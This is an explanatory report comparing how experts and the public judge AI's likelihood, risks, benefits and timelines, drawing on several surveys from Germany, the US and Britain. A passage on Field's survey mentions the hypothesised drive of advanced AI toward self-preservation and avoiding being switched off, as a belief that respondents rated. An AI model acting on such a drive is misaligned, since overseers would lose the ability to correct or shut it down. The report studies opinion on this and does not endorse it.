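On average, the experts in the German study rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did (25.2 versus 12.7). The two groups largely agreed on which scenarios were more likely than others (a correlation of 0.73), but the exceptions include several of the most alarming scenarios.

| In 10 years | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
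|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 | 39.3 | 23.3 |
| AI is more intelligent than humans | 17.6 | −5.9 | 49.0 | 15.7 |
| AI leads to personal loneliness | 25.9 | −21.6 | 39.8 | 17.6 |
| AI drives cars independently | 68.9 | 60.2 | 36.1 | −11.1 |
| AI decides on medical treatments | 29.7 | 47.4 | 45.9 | 12.8 |
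| AI supervises people's behaviour in public | 55.2 | 70.8 | 45.8 | 61.5 |
| AI writes news independently | 55.5 | 81.0 | 50.3 | 70.2 |
| AI favours certain groups of people | 13.0 | 66.7 | 38.2 | 62.3 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 67.7 | 90.5 | 68.4 | 77.8 |

The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would become conscious, escape human control, treat people as a threat, make them lonely or destroy humanity. The experts thought it more likely that AI would spy on people, favour some groups over others and help criminals, and they rated all three as riskier than the public did. The experts' concern is mostly about what people and institutions will do with AI.

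On average, the public leaned towards thinking human extinction wouldn't happen, while the experts nearly ruled it out. But some of the public's answers to this scenario are hard to take at face value. The last question asked people to assume that the development had come true and to say whether that would be positive or negative. The destruction of humanity should score close to −100, and the experts gave it −80.8. The public's average was −43.4, less negative than the −50.6 it gave to AI supervising people's private lives.

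The most likely reason is that some panel members, who earned about one euro for a ten-minute survey, answered without much thought, even though they had passed an attention check. Random answers average out at zero, so they move every average towards the middle. That probably explains part of the 56-point difference over the likelihood of extinction. It can't explain the difference over human control, where the experts' average was well below zero and the public's was above it. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so the expert average for each one is imprecise, but a 42-point difference is probably too large to be due to sampling error.

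On average, the German public leaned towards expecting AI to be more intelligent than humans within ten years, and towards expecting humans to lose control of it in that time. The experts leaned the other way on both. If the public is complacent about each new model, the main reason doesn't seem to be a belief that powerful AI is far away, at least in Germany.

Which group is more pessimistic about jobs also depends on the occupation. Pew found that 64 percent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39 percent of experts. But experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62 percent against 33 percent) and lawyers (38 percent against 23 percent). The two groups agreed about cashiers, and the public was more likely to expect fewer jobs for teachers and doctors.

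### The difference over benefits

The German public gave the scenarios an average benefit rating of −5.2, so it considered the typical one slightly useless, while the experts' average was 15.3. This gap of 20.5 points was larger than the gaps for risk (15.4) and likelihood (12.5).

In Pew's survey, 56 percent of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 17 percent of the public agreed. For its effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73 and 23 percent. In medicine, where the public was most hopeful, 84 percent of experts and 44 percent of the public expected a positive effect. In Britain, 36 percent of the public said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the researchers surveyed by the UCL team.

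The German experts and the public disagreed more about the overall value of the scenario "AI destroys many jobs" than about its likelihood or risk. The experts thought it somewhat likelier than the public did (56.5 against 45.7), and the two groups rated its risk almost equally. But the public gave it an overall value of −33.5, while the experts gave it a nearly neutral 2.9. The survey didn't ask for reasons. Perhaps the experts were thinking of the tedious work that would disappear, or the cheaper goods that would follow, and were less worried about their own salaries.

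Bao's work shows the same pattern in individuals. Latent class analysis, the statistical method it uses, sorts people into groups whose answers follow a similar pattern. Someone who sees high benefits and low risks has a positive profile, and someone who sees high levels of both is ambivalent. Sceptics see high risks and low benefits, while indifferent people see little of either. The analysis also produced an "ambiguous" group, which is not part of this four-way scheme. Bao and two co-authors published the comparison in 2025, and O’Donovan and colleagues give its figures:

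| Profile | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |

About 62 percent of scientists were in the positive or ambivalent groups, which both saw high benefits, compared with 26 percent of the public. About 50 percent of scientists were in the sceptical or ambivalent groups, which both saw high risks, compared with 47 percent of the public. By this measure, scientists and the public differed little over risks but much more over benefits.

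The profiles also provide a test of the affect heuristic, the idea that people judge both risks and benefits from one general feeling. The heuristic doesn't describe the scientists well, since the largest group of them saw AI as both very useful and very risky. It fits the public better. In the German study, members of the public who saw more risk in AI strongly tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), while the tendency was weaker among experts (−0.30).

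The public and experts may disagree about AI's benefits partly because experts are more likely to receive them. Pew asked both groups whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally. Among experts, 76 percent said benefit and 15 percent said harm, compared with 24 percent and 43 percent of the public. Nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, and 61 percent of those users found it extremely or very helpful. Only a third of the public had used one, and a third of those users found it that helpful. AI researchers have skills that are in demand because of AI, so most of them are probably right to expect to gain from it, while a cashier who expects to lose from it may also be right.

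### How much each group lets risk count

Brauner and colleagues also tested whether the two groups give risk different weight in their overall judgment. They used a regression, a method that estimates how strongly one rating depends on others. They averaged each person's ratings and found the equations that best predicted overall value from risk and benefit. On the scale from −100 to +100, these are:

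public: value ≈ −3.6 − (0.36 × risk) + (0.70 × benefit)

experts: value ≈ −10.1 − (0.20 × risk) + (0.62 × benefit)

If two members of the public rate AI's risks the same but one rates its benefits 10 points higher, the equation predicts an overall value 7 points higher for that person. A risk rating 10 points higher lowers the predicted value by 3.6 points, so the public gives benefit about twice as much weight as risk. Experts give benefit about three times as much weight as risk. They give benefit no more weight than the public does, but they give risk only a little more than half as much.

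The same equations suggest that the difference over benefits matters more than twice as much as either difference over risk, although Brauner and colleagues don't make this calculation. The public's average overall value was −19.7 and the experts' was −4.0. If the public rated the benefits as highly as the experts did, but kept its own risk ratings and weights, its predicted value would rise by about 14 points to −5.3, close to the experts' figure. Adopting the experts' lower risk ratings instead would raise it by about 6 points, as would adopting the weight that experts give to risk. Together, these changes would more than close the gap, partly because the experts' equation starts from a lower baseline.

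The public's ratings of AI's benefits and its overall value were so closely correlated (0.87) that many people may have been expressing the same general liking or dislike in both answers. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that persuading people of AI's benefits would change their overall view.

The three-to-one ratio is also less reliable than it looks. In an appendix, the team repeated the analysis by scenario instead of by person and found that riskier scenarios got lower overall values to nearly the same extent in both groups, with a weight on risk of −0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public. Benefit counted only about 1.6 times as much as risk for experts and 1.4 times as much for the public. Experts therefore seem to give risk about as much weight as the public does when comparing one use of AI with another. But experts who see a lot of risk in AI are less likely to think badly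 of AI as a whole than members of the public who see a lot of risk. That finding needs confirming in a larger sample, since the analysis by person involves only 119 experts.

### Whether better information would close the gap

These surveys give the deficit model some support, since experts know more about AI and gave lower risk ratings on average. The support is strongest for self-driving cars. The German experts considered them fairly safe, but the public didn't, and 51 percent of Pew's experts thought AI already drove better than professional drivers, compared with 19 percent of the public. Familiarity with how these systems perform could well explain these differences.

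Knowledge does not generally seem to reduce concern about AI. Experts were about as worried as the public about bias, surveillance and crime, or more so. Almost as many experts as members of the public also feared that the government would do too little to regulate AI, 56 percent compared with roughly six in ten, according to Pew.

Studies of the public alone have produced conflicting results about whether people who know more about AI see it as riskier. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT considered AI riskier. They also cite a 2020 study by Crockett and colleagues, in which computer science students, who presumably knew more about AI than the general public, trusted it more and saw less risk. But people who distrust computers seldom choose to study computer science, so the students' knowledge may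 not explain the difference.

Pew's experts also differed from the public in that three quarters of them were men, and men were more positive about AI in both groups. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22 and 12 percent among the public. The difference between men and women was larger among the experts, so expertise doesn't bring people to a single view. But sex explains only a little of the gap between experts and the public. Female experts were more positive than men in the public, and if half of the experts had been women, about 50 percent of the experts would have been positive instead of 56 percent, which is still far above the public's 17 percent.

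The survey results give modest support to Sjöberg's suggestion that people see less danger in the risks they manage. Experts at private companies were somewhat more likely than those at universities to be positive about AI's effect on the country (63 percent against 55 percent), and much less likely to lack confidence in companies to develop it responsibly (39 percent against 60 percent). But university experts were still much closer to industry experts than to the public in how much good they expected AI to do, so working for an AI company can't be the main reason for experts' optimism.

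The deficit model therefore explains some disagreements about particular technologies but not the overall pattern. It explains disagreements about benefits better than those about risks, since people who hardly use AI may not know what it can do for them. But even if the public knew everything the experts know about AI, they might still conclude that most of the gains will go to other people.

### Scenarios and actual systems

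All of these surveys took place before the models of 2025 and 2026, so either group may have changed its mind since. The results look more recent than they are. *Charting the AI perception gap* (Brauner et al., 2026) appeared in a journal in April 2026, but a separate paper on its public sample had come out in 2024. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, still used Pew's figures from 2024 to compare experts and the public, according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026).

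Differences in language and country also make the comparisons less exact. The German public answered in German and the experts in English, so small differences in wording could have shifted the ratings. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from around the world in 2024 with the British public in 2023, although they found no substantial difference between the British researchers and the others. Pew's comparison is the cleanest, since both groups lived in the United States and answered within a few months of each other. Pew also found the large difference over benefits, which makes it less likely that language or country explains it.

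People rated only short phrases, which is a more serious problem for the "real AGI" hypothesis. "AI writes news independently" could suggest today's chatbots to one person and a fully automated newsroom to another. Nobody saw a description of an actual model, or of two models that differed only in ability, so the surveys can't show whether concern rises when a system gets slightly better at hacking or biology. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such short scenarios capture quick emotional reactions more than considered judgments.

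Still, the ratings show that the public finds other kinds of AI more threatening than superhuman machines. The German public gave its highest risk rating to criminals misusing AI, followed by AI supervising people's private lives, determining warfare, administering justice, making political decisions, knowing everything about a person, and deciding who gets hired or fired. Humans losing control of AI came eighth, and AI becoming more intelligent than humans ranked lower still. Some of these ratings probably reflect likelihood as well as severity, since the end of humanity scored below automated hiring. But people who regarded everything short of AGI as a harmless tool would be unlikely to rate so many uses of ordinary AI as the greatest risks.

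The hypothesis better fits the ratings for the scenario in which AI is more intelligent than humans, with no mention of what it does. The public rated its risk at 49.0 and the experts at 15.7, one of the larger differences in the study. Many lay people seem to find superhuman intelligence alarming in itself. The experts gave much higher risk ratings to AI that writes the news or watches people in public, and neither task requires a machine smarter than a person.

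## How far experts agree among themselves

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, considers it practically zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both estimates ("P(doom)" is slang for this probability). When experts disagree this much, the average in any survey depends heavily on which of them answered. It also depends on how the question is worded, which sometimes shifts forecast dates by decades.

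### Tools and agents

Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning to find out the reasons for the disagreement. Two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent researched AI safety. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about one in ten replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

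Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and Field looked at which answers tended to go together. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The "uncontrollable agent" view combines the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

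The two camps are patterns in the answers, and many people don't fit neatly into either. For example, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

In the same survey of people who publish AI research, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which is close to the attitude attributed to the public in the "real AGI" hypothesis. Those who agreed were also somewhat more likely to consider catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of 0.33). So the mechanism in the hypothesis may be real, but it isn't limited to lay people.

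Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. One concept in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is central to MIRI's case, but only 21 percent of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. The better respondents knew it, the less they tended to believe that we can always turn AIs off (a correlation of −0.30) or that the risks are overstated (−0.23).

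This is weak support for the deficit model. Based on the squared correlations, familiarity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in one belief and 5 percent in the other. Familiarity was not clearly related to the belief that researchers should be concerned. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, and part of the pattern may come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and worry about AI as part of their job.

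Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't discuss AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 participants reached this part of the study, so it could have missed a small effect, but a few minutes' reading clearly didn't convince the sceptics.

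The largest differences were between professions. Average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry. Experts would therefore appear more alarmed in a survey that recruited mostly from safety organisations than in one that recruited from engineering teams.

Industry researchers sometimes expect more from AI than academics do, however. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research, so that each generation of systems helps to build a better one. Twenty named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at frontier companies that it would lead to explosive growth. People at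 those companies see unreleased models and may know something the academics don't, but they also work among colleagues who commonly believe in rapid progress.

Researchers also disagree about what to do. About half of Field's 2025 sample wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible, 42 percent wanted it "eventually, but not soon", and 7 percent never wanted it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys' questions are too different to show that opinion has shifted.

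Specialists in other fields are no more united. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a July 2026 survey of foreign policy experts, who agreed that governments are failing to keep up with AI but disagreed about almost everything else.

### Whether current models are intelligent

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 percent said current systems based on language models are intelligent, while about 40 percent thought future systems based on similar technology would be.

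The experts surveyed largely agreed on what intelligence requires. More than 80 percent chose generalisation (handling new types of data and situations), adaptability and reasoning, and between 54 and 59 percent thought current systems lacked each of these. When they picked intelligent entities from a list that included animals, current language models ranked between ants and amoebas.

Yet researchers' views on whether the models were intelligent varied partly with career stage. About 56 percent of students and 48 percent of postdoctoral researchers said the models were intelligent, while 77 percent of senior researchers said they were not. The 16 percent of researchers whose goal was to create intelligent technology were also more likely to consider the models intelligent. People who already believe in the technology may choose to build it, or working on it may persuade them. Either way,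 the "expert view" at a conference that attracts builders will differ from the view at one that attracts linguists.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, found similar scepticism in a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

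Later results make that judgment look weaker. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, rose from 2 percent to 24 percent with OpenAI's o3 model and reached 94 percent by September 2026. In the same month, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that systems of this general type can't reason.

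They don't settle the AAAI question, though, because a system can excel at mathematics and still fail most definitions of AGI. It is also unclear what the respondents meant by "current approaches". If they meant training larger models on more text, they may still be right, because recent progress has also depended on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), on giving models longer to think, and on software that lets them work as agents. If they meant neural networks in general, they have much less reason for confidence than they had in early 2025.

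### How wording changes a forecast

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. It ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered questions about when machines would be able to do all human work.

The survey described this milestone in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is possible when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations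 by 2116, 69 years later.

The survey also varied how people expressed their forecasts. On the question about tasks, half the participants gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and the rest gave the chance they saw within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year, then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50 percent in 2047, the survey's result. That date can look like a consensus even if few of the individual forecasts are close to it.

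Nobody knows for certain why occupations seem so much harder to automate than tasks. People may picture surgeons, judges and priests when asked about "every occupation", but a list of things a computer could do when asked about "every task". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range instead of a single year. Combined this way, researchers' answers give a 20 percent chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The range is a better summary because it clearly shows the uncertainty.

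The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest. They were already changing quickly, since only a year earlier the forecast for automating all tasks had been 2060. The newest survey, of more than 1,000 researchers, dates from December 2024, although its report is dated September 2026. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but it took less than two years.

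The 2023 survey also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up, so a journalist could accurately report either "one in twenty" or "one in six". When people who had chosen to attend a debate on the subject at Harvard were asked a similar question, their median answer was about 50 percent.

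A 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe is enormous by the standards of nuclear safety, but a researcher could accept that estimate and still worry more about something else. The estimate is therefore compatible with the UCL survey, in which about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament in which 169 forecasters from the two groups discussed catastrophic risks in several stages (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys both groups and a sample of the American public repeatedly over three years.

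LEAP defines experts broadly. The 277 experts in its *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Fewer than half were computer scientists or worked in industry. The public sample is also somewhat unusual, because many of its members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research.

The following figures are from spring 2026. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the other rows come from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

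| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to affect the United States positively over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Pew found the public more worried than experts about major harm from AI, but in LEAP the public gave a major disaster the lowest probability of any group. One reason may be that LEAP asked about a specific event, whereas Pew's "major harm to humans" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. People who dislike where AI is going can agree that such harm is likely without having a disaster in mind. Fifty deaths is also a low threshold for a technology that may run power grids and weapons,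 and experts may be more aware of that. The public also expected slower progress, which leaves less time for powerful systems to cause a disaster before 2050. But Pew and LEAP surveyed different kinds of experts, nearly two years apart, so the wording may not explain the whole reversal.

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, defined as killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, depended heavily on how capable AI becomes. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent in the institute's slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and at 10 percent in its rapid scenario, in which AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

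These experts therefore associate most of the risk of global catastrophe with something like AGI. But they expect smaller disasters to come mainly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, neither of which requires such a system. Whether experts see danger as a matter of kind or of degree may depend on how large a disaster they are asked about.

The experts also thought large benefits were possible. In the panel's next survey, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10 percent a year in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. The median expert gave the same probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100 in a rapid scenario.

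The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of existing before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

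Strictly speaking, the panel was forecasting its own opinion, because AGI would count as having arrived once more than half the panelists agreed that it had. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid progress" would also answer 23 percent, while thinking there is almost no chance that most of them will. Critics pointed this out in the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its wording.

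### Who has forecast progress best

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

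Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones, and some were still far too low. In August 2025 Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32 percent at the end of 2026, but it was already 40 percent at the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

This is one writer's review of selected questions, and other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in one survey put the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score at 40 percent, which was almost exactly right. Forecasts for several other tests were also close. Forecasters can evidently do well over a short period, but their largest miss was on a dangerous capability. They forecast a score of 62 percent on Cybench, a cybersecurity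 test, and the result was 82 percent.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, by about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect the eight-hour software milestone sooner. Todd's ranking describes the past 18 months and may not hold over the next year and a half.

Individual experts' forecasts still differ widely. In November 2026, as Digg reported, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65 percent. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. They may disagree less than it appears, since "minimal" AGI is presumably easier to reach than AI that beats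 every expert, and full automation would also require robots. But governments would have about a year to prepare for AGI under Legg's forecast, and well over a decade before full automation under Erdil's.

### Capabilities and danger

Experts have a better recent record than the public on what AI can do, but that doesn't guarantee they are better judges of how dangerous it is. Todd's review gives an example of accuracy about AI's abilities differing from accuracy about its consequences. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, even though many of the same people badly underestimated the technology.

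Forecasting danger also means guessing who will use a system, how well others will defend themselves and whether governments will act in time. The LEAP forecasters broadly agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. An AI system's mathematics score can't settle that question, and AI researchers have no special expertise in how legislatures respond to accidents.

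Capability forecasts still matter, because estimates of danger depend on them. Suppose someone accepts the median expert's figures of 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress, and for simplicity considers only these two scenarios. If this person gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, the overall risk of catastrophe by 2100 is:

(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.6%

If the events of 2026 persuade the same person to raise the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 60 percent, the risk becomes 6.8 percent. So people who underestimated progress have good reason to revise a low estimate of danger that depended on slow progress. But evidence about progress can test only the estimated chance of rapid progress. Nobody has tested the estimates of 2 percent risk under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress, and the result depends on them just as much.

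Some forecasts of lesser dangers are easier to check. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. For 2026, the median LEAP expert expected $25 billion if AI progressed slowly and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. The FBI's next annual figure will show whether experts were about right, although it will also depend on how many victims report their losses.

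## What people mean by AGI and superintelligence

The "real AGI" hypothesis is right only if lay people recognise some future machine as different in kind from today's AI and find it much more alarming, whether or not they call it AGI. Surveys and experiments in the United States have tested parts of this, and they suggest that the term "AGI" means little to most people and that a machine worries them somewhat more if it acts on its own.

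### Forecasts without definitions

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey shows how Americans use the terms when nobody explains them. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes one round from 2021 and two from 2023, with about 3,500 participants in all. Among the 2023 participants who didn't answer "never", the median guess was that AGI was two years away and that human-level AI and superintelligence were each five years away.

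The Sentience Institute, the research group that runs AIMS, didn't define the terms because it wanted to learn what people already understood by them. The order of respondents' estimates makes little sense under the usual definitions, because AGI would itself be a human-level machine and so shouldn't arrive three years before human-level AI. At the time, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in 2032 and a human-level system before that.

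"General" may sound less demanding than the other two terms. Someone who has watched a chatbot write a poem and then explain a tax form could reasonably call it general AI, while "human-level" and "superintelligence" both name a standard it has to reach. People may also have been guessing, since two and five years are answers anyone might give for an unfamiliar term, and in that case the three-year difference means nothing. The medians also can't show how any one person ordered the three terms.

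Some respondents thought AGI had already arrived. The entertainment site BroBible, citing New Scientist, puts their share at 30 percent. BroBible describes AGI as AI that can perform any task a human can, but AIMS respondents saw no such definition, so many of them may have had ChatGPT in mind. If answers that AGI had already arrived counted as zero years in the forecasts, they would also help explain why the median for AGI was so low.

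These answers are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that people dismiss warnings because they think AGI is far away. Half of those who gave a number expected it within two years. Many Americans apparently believe that AI already thinks at least as well as they do, so "human-level" AI may not seem distant to them either. YouGov asked Americans whether AI was better or worse at thinking than each of 14 people, including the respondent. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more respondents rated above AI than below it.

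### Sentient machines

Lay people might instead draw the line at sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain and pleasure. In AIMS, 18.8 percent said that sentient AI already existed. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the share had hardly changed by late 2024, when 17 percent of 1,099 adults said yes, 45 percent said no and 38 percent weren't sure. Among 1,510 people asked the same question on Prolific, a website where many researchers find participants, only 11 percent said yes. Prolific users knew more about AI and saw less risk in it, which matters for the experiments described below.

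In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined this as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions, such as sights and sounds, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain. The median answer was 5 percent among the public and 1 percent among researchers. The public's mean was 16 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures. For 2100, the medians were 60 percent for the public and 70 percent for researchers.

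The two groups therefore had similar expectations about whether machines will have experiences, but they disagreed about which tasks require them. Most of the public thought AI would need experiences to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of researchers thought required them. So a lay person who hears about an AI that can do a judge's job may assume it is conscious, while a researcher may think of it as a very good program.

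This is some of the best evidence that lay people have a separate category for "real" AI, and it suggests how they could misjudge a dangerous system. Someone who assumes that great ability requires feelings might think a program without feelings is limited and therefore safe.

The public also tended to link subjective experience with danger. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of the public respondents agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 percent disagreed. Many of the researchers made the same link, with 46 percent agreeing and 25 percent disagreeing.

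In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63 percent of respondents supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, 69 percent a ban on sentient AI, and 72 percent a global ban on robot-human hybrids. Hybrids drew the most opposition even though they needn't be especially intelligent. The Sentience Institute suggests that people may be protecting what they see as distinctively human. If so, some of their objections may have little to do with the harm these machines could cause.

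These percentages are probably too high, however, because people tend to agree with survey statements. In the same research, 71 percent said they supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37 percent said they opposed it when asked about opposition instead, which adds up to 108 percent. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a ban, with 31 percent of the public agreeing that governments should ban AI with subjective experience and 41 percent disagreeing.

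### Expert-level and superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that did define its terms. The firm questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that commissioned the survey, is not a neutral sponsor, since it led the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

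Respondents read about "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI", which are roughly what this report calls AGI and superintelligence. Expert-level AI pursues complex goals independently and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Examples included running a research project from start to finish and learning entirely new skills. Superhuman AI significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, improves itself and can outmanoeuvre human organisations.

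Bryson Gillette counted people as "not bought in" if they thought the technology should never be developed, or should be developed only once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. People were "bought in" if they thought development should be left to normal business processes or should go as fast as possible.

| View of development | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
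| Not bought in | 56% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% |

The 8-point difference is probably real, since the same people answered both questions. Nearly all of it comes from people with ambiguous views of Expert-level AI, because the share who were bought in hardly changed. Bryson Gillette also reports that 18 percent of those who weren't bought in on Superhuman AI were ambiguous or bought in on Expert-level AI. These people, about 12 percent of all adults (0.18 × 64), clearly distinguished between the two. About half of adults opposed both under current conditions. At least 3 percent must have opposed Expert-level AI but not Superhuman AI, an odd position that suggests some answers were careless.

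If most people saw superintelligence as the point where danger begins, the difference should be far larger than 8 points. Even this difference may partly reflect the descriptions, because respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from Expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from Superhuman AI. They also read that many AI researchers believe Expert-level AI could lead to Superhuman AI within months or even weeks. Few respondents believed this, and respondents overall expected Superhuman AI to take much longer. AIMS respondents, who were given no definitions, had the same median date for human-level AI and superintelligence, so people can evidently tell the two apart when someone explains them.

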